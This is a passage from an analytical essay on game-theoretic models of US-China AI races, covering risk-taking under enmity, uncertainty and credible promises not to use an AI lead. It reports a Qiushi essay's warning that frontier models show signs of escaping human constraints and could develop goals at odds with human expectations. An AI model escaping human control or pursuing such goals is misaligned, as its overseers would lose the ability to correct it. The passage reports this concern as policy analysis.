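So far the danger of racing has been a fixed number. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let each state choose how careful to be. Being careful slows a state down, and the winner's chance of avoiding disaster depends on how careful it was. Enmity, which plays the same role as W, is how much a state loses when its rival succeeds.

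In the clearest case, the faster state always wins and both know how capable the other is. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster is then the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.9, that chance is only one in three. If enmity is 0.3 instead, the leader takes no risk. A usable lead therefore also contributes to the shared danger, because states cut more corners when they have more to lose from coming second. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar effect of hostility. If two rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

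Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race to build a technology decisive when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The term does not refer to the military advantage that follows. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety is more likely to help a competitor win.

Knowing a rival's capability can let states relax if they are far apart, but it leads them to cut corners to get ahead if they are close. On balance, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this knowledge makes a race safer unless the race is highly decisive. In their main example, openness starts to add to the danger once decisiveness passes the equivalent of a σ of about 0.17. The σ of 0.1 used in the table above is past that point, though the two models differ in other ways.

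They illustrate this with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the United States how close the two countries were. President Eisenhower sped up a delayed American satellite programme, which first succeeded four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race. These cases fit the model, but South Africa's neighbours might not have been able to race even if they had known.

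The loser's carelessness can also matter. If both states' precautions count equally and neither state knows how capable it is, the formula for that case implies that at an enmity of 0.9 they invest 45 percent less in safety than if only the winner's precautions counted, unless they were already as safe as possible. This is because a state's own caution helps it only half as much if it wins, and if it loses, it has little left to protect. A second racer's danger gave a state a reason to hold back in Gan's game, but here the same kind of danger makes both states more reckless.

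Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer is as dangerous as two, so a country in their game has no reason to stay cautious once its rival has sped up, however large the danger. But in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a state pauses alone if C is large enough, because it might still win and do so safely.

They also extend their game over many rounds, in any of which someone may develop AGI. Until someone does, both countries earn something from the AI they have. In the earlier example with prizes of 10 and 2, speeding up alone gained a country 2 on average. Subtracting a shared cost of 1 leaves a temptation to speed up of 1. If each country picked one course and kept to it, a cautious country would have to earn more each round than one that sped up alone for caution to be the better choice. The table shows how much more.

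| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Extra earnings needed from caution |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |

Restraint is therefore easier while AGI still seems far away. Even then, the condition is hard to meet, because a country that speeds up will often earn more from its AI in the meantime, not less. It is easier to meet if both countries would speed up permanently as soon as either did. If AGI is distant enough, it is then enough that both earn more by being cautious together than by rushing together.

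Root also finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and acknowledge that real governments may not.

### Acting on a guess

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States responded by rapidly building its own. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

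A state deciding whether to race for AI must guess both how large its rival's lead is and what the rival could do with it. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Z, the value of control in Gan's game, is 8, and that otherwise Z is 0. Because the payoffs rise linearly with Z, a state that goes by averages should act as if Z were about 2.67, which is where the prisoner's dilemma begins. If the chance is one in four, the average is 2, the point above which a state is tempted to race against a paused rival.

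A sceptic could therefore convince a government that a lead in AI is probably useless and still not persuade it to pause alone. If the government saw a one in three chance that a lead could be used, it would value its rival's restraint at 1.3, even though it thinks the true value is most likely 0.1. A government that particularly feared the worst case would value that restraint more.

The rival's beliefs also matter, even if they are wrong. A government may be confident that nobody can find its submarines, but its rival could disagree and make a threat, or start a war that it wrongly expects to win, as Germany did against the Soviet Union in 1941. Even a failed attack can do terrible harm, so a state can have good reason to want its rival to pause even if it is sure that an attack would fail.

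Better evidence would remove some of this uncertainty. AISI's tests already show which simulated networks a model can break into. No similar test can show that an AI would find every submarine in a real war, so doubts about the most frightening uses of a lead are likely to last longest.

### What the two governments have said

Public statements give a little evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe, though they are more specific about the dangers of AI than about the uses of a lead. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (青原, 2026, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). It added that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and might even threaten human survival.

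The essay also says that AI is reshaping the international balance of power. It criticizes "certain countries" for repeatedly imposing export controls and for treating AI as a tool and a security matter, which it says has reduced trust between the great powers and slowed progress on controlling military AI. It does not say that the country with the best AI could coerce the others.

It is easy to read too much into this. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that some may take it as the journal's own view, and that it does not call for slowing down. Qiushi's follow-up article, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), says AI must always remain under human control, but recommends starting cooperation in less sensitive areas such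 as disaster relief and public health.

The American statements are less detailed. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting adds little, according to jacquesthibs.

Some evidence suggests that Americans close to policy believe in a decisive lead. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The same year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman, who cite both, think such statements give China and Russia good reason to worry. But neither the commission nor Amodei speaks for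 the American government, and Katzke and Futerman thought at the time that most American policymakers wanted a general technological lead, not a race to superintelligence.

In the models' terms, officials in both countries seem to put C above zero. Their statements don't show whether they put it above 1.6 or 8.9, or how useful they think a lead would be. A government might also exaggerate the danger to make its rival slow down, or play it down to avoid slowing down itself.

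### Can a leader promise not to use its lead?

A state that is unwilling to pause might try to keep its lead but make it less frightening. Patell and Guest, writing for American policymakers, consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their main aim is to prevent a frightened rival from attacking first. A convincing promise would also reduce how much the rival stood to lose by pausing alone.

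The rival has two reasons to doubt such a promise. The United States would make the promise while it still feared retaliation, but would have to keep it after AI had removed that fear. American intentions might also change, either because power changes the people who hold it or because a new president takes office. Iran experienced the second kind of change when the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018.

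Patell and Guest's formal model shows how large a penalty has to be to make a promise believable. Suppose dominating its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader. If the penalty for breaking a promise were a loss of reputation worth 20, the leader would make the promise, wait until its AI was ready and then break it. The penalty would have to be at least 100. Voters rarely punish a president so severely for deceiving a foreign adversary, and a country that dominated the world might no longer need a good reputation.

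Spending money to prove good intentions works even less well. Suppose a preventive war would cost the leader 30. A peaceful leader would pay up to 30 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, because avoiding the war would also let it win the 100. An aggressive leader would be willing to match anything a peaceful one would spend, so the spending is no evidence of peaceful aims.

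Patell and Guest's more specific proposals try to make an attack harder or more costly.

| Proposal | What it would show a rival | Why the rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Give Congress more control over decisions to attack | One president could not easily act alone | An attack by machines might be over before legal limits applied |
| Instruct American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty | The systems would refuse to help with an attack | The United States could change the instructions or keep a secret system |
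| Keep many American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after an attack | The chips might be worth little compared with dominance |
| Build weapons that fire only in response to aggression | Those weapons could not strike first | The United States could deceive their sensors or keep other weapons |
| Make key American systems shut down after a first strike | An attack would hurt the United States at once | The United States could build replacements |

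Patell and Guest regard the last three as speculative and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. Chips held abroad seem the most practical of these, because American companies could keep using them remotely. But an attacker might try to retake the chips by force while attacking its rival.

Several of the proposals also depend on proving that something does not exist. Inspectors might confirm that a known AI system refuses to plan an attack, but they would also have to rule out hidden data centres running a different system. Even an AI that refused to design weapons could make scientific discoveries that people then used to build weapons.

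Uncertainty makes the leader's task easier, because its promise not to use a lead can prevent an attack even if the rival doesn't fully trust it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the leader would get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that the leader would then use it. The overall chance of domination is 10 percent. If the rival would lose 500 from being dominated, its expected loss is 50, and it would accept a preventive war in which it expected to lose 40. Lowering the chance that the leader would use its advantage from 40 to 30 percent would cut the expected loss to 37.5, and the rival would hold back. If the rival expected to catch up within a few years, it would need to trust the promise only until then.

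The doubts that make a one-in-three chance of control frightening can therefore also make a modest reassurance worthwhile. But keeping a rival from starting a war is easier than getting it to stop developing AI. In this example, the rival would still expect to lose 37.5, so it might keep racing to reduce that loss.

The leader could also share some of what its lead produces. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side gains by keeping to the pact, so it does not rely on a promise about the distant future. But if being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only for some sizes of lead. The leader would also have to choose discoveries that did not help its rival build the technology the rival had given up, which would be difficult with general-purpose AI.

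Reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might infer from new American rules for weapons developed with AI that such weapons were on the way. A rival that had doubted whether an AI lead could be used would then have reason to think it could.
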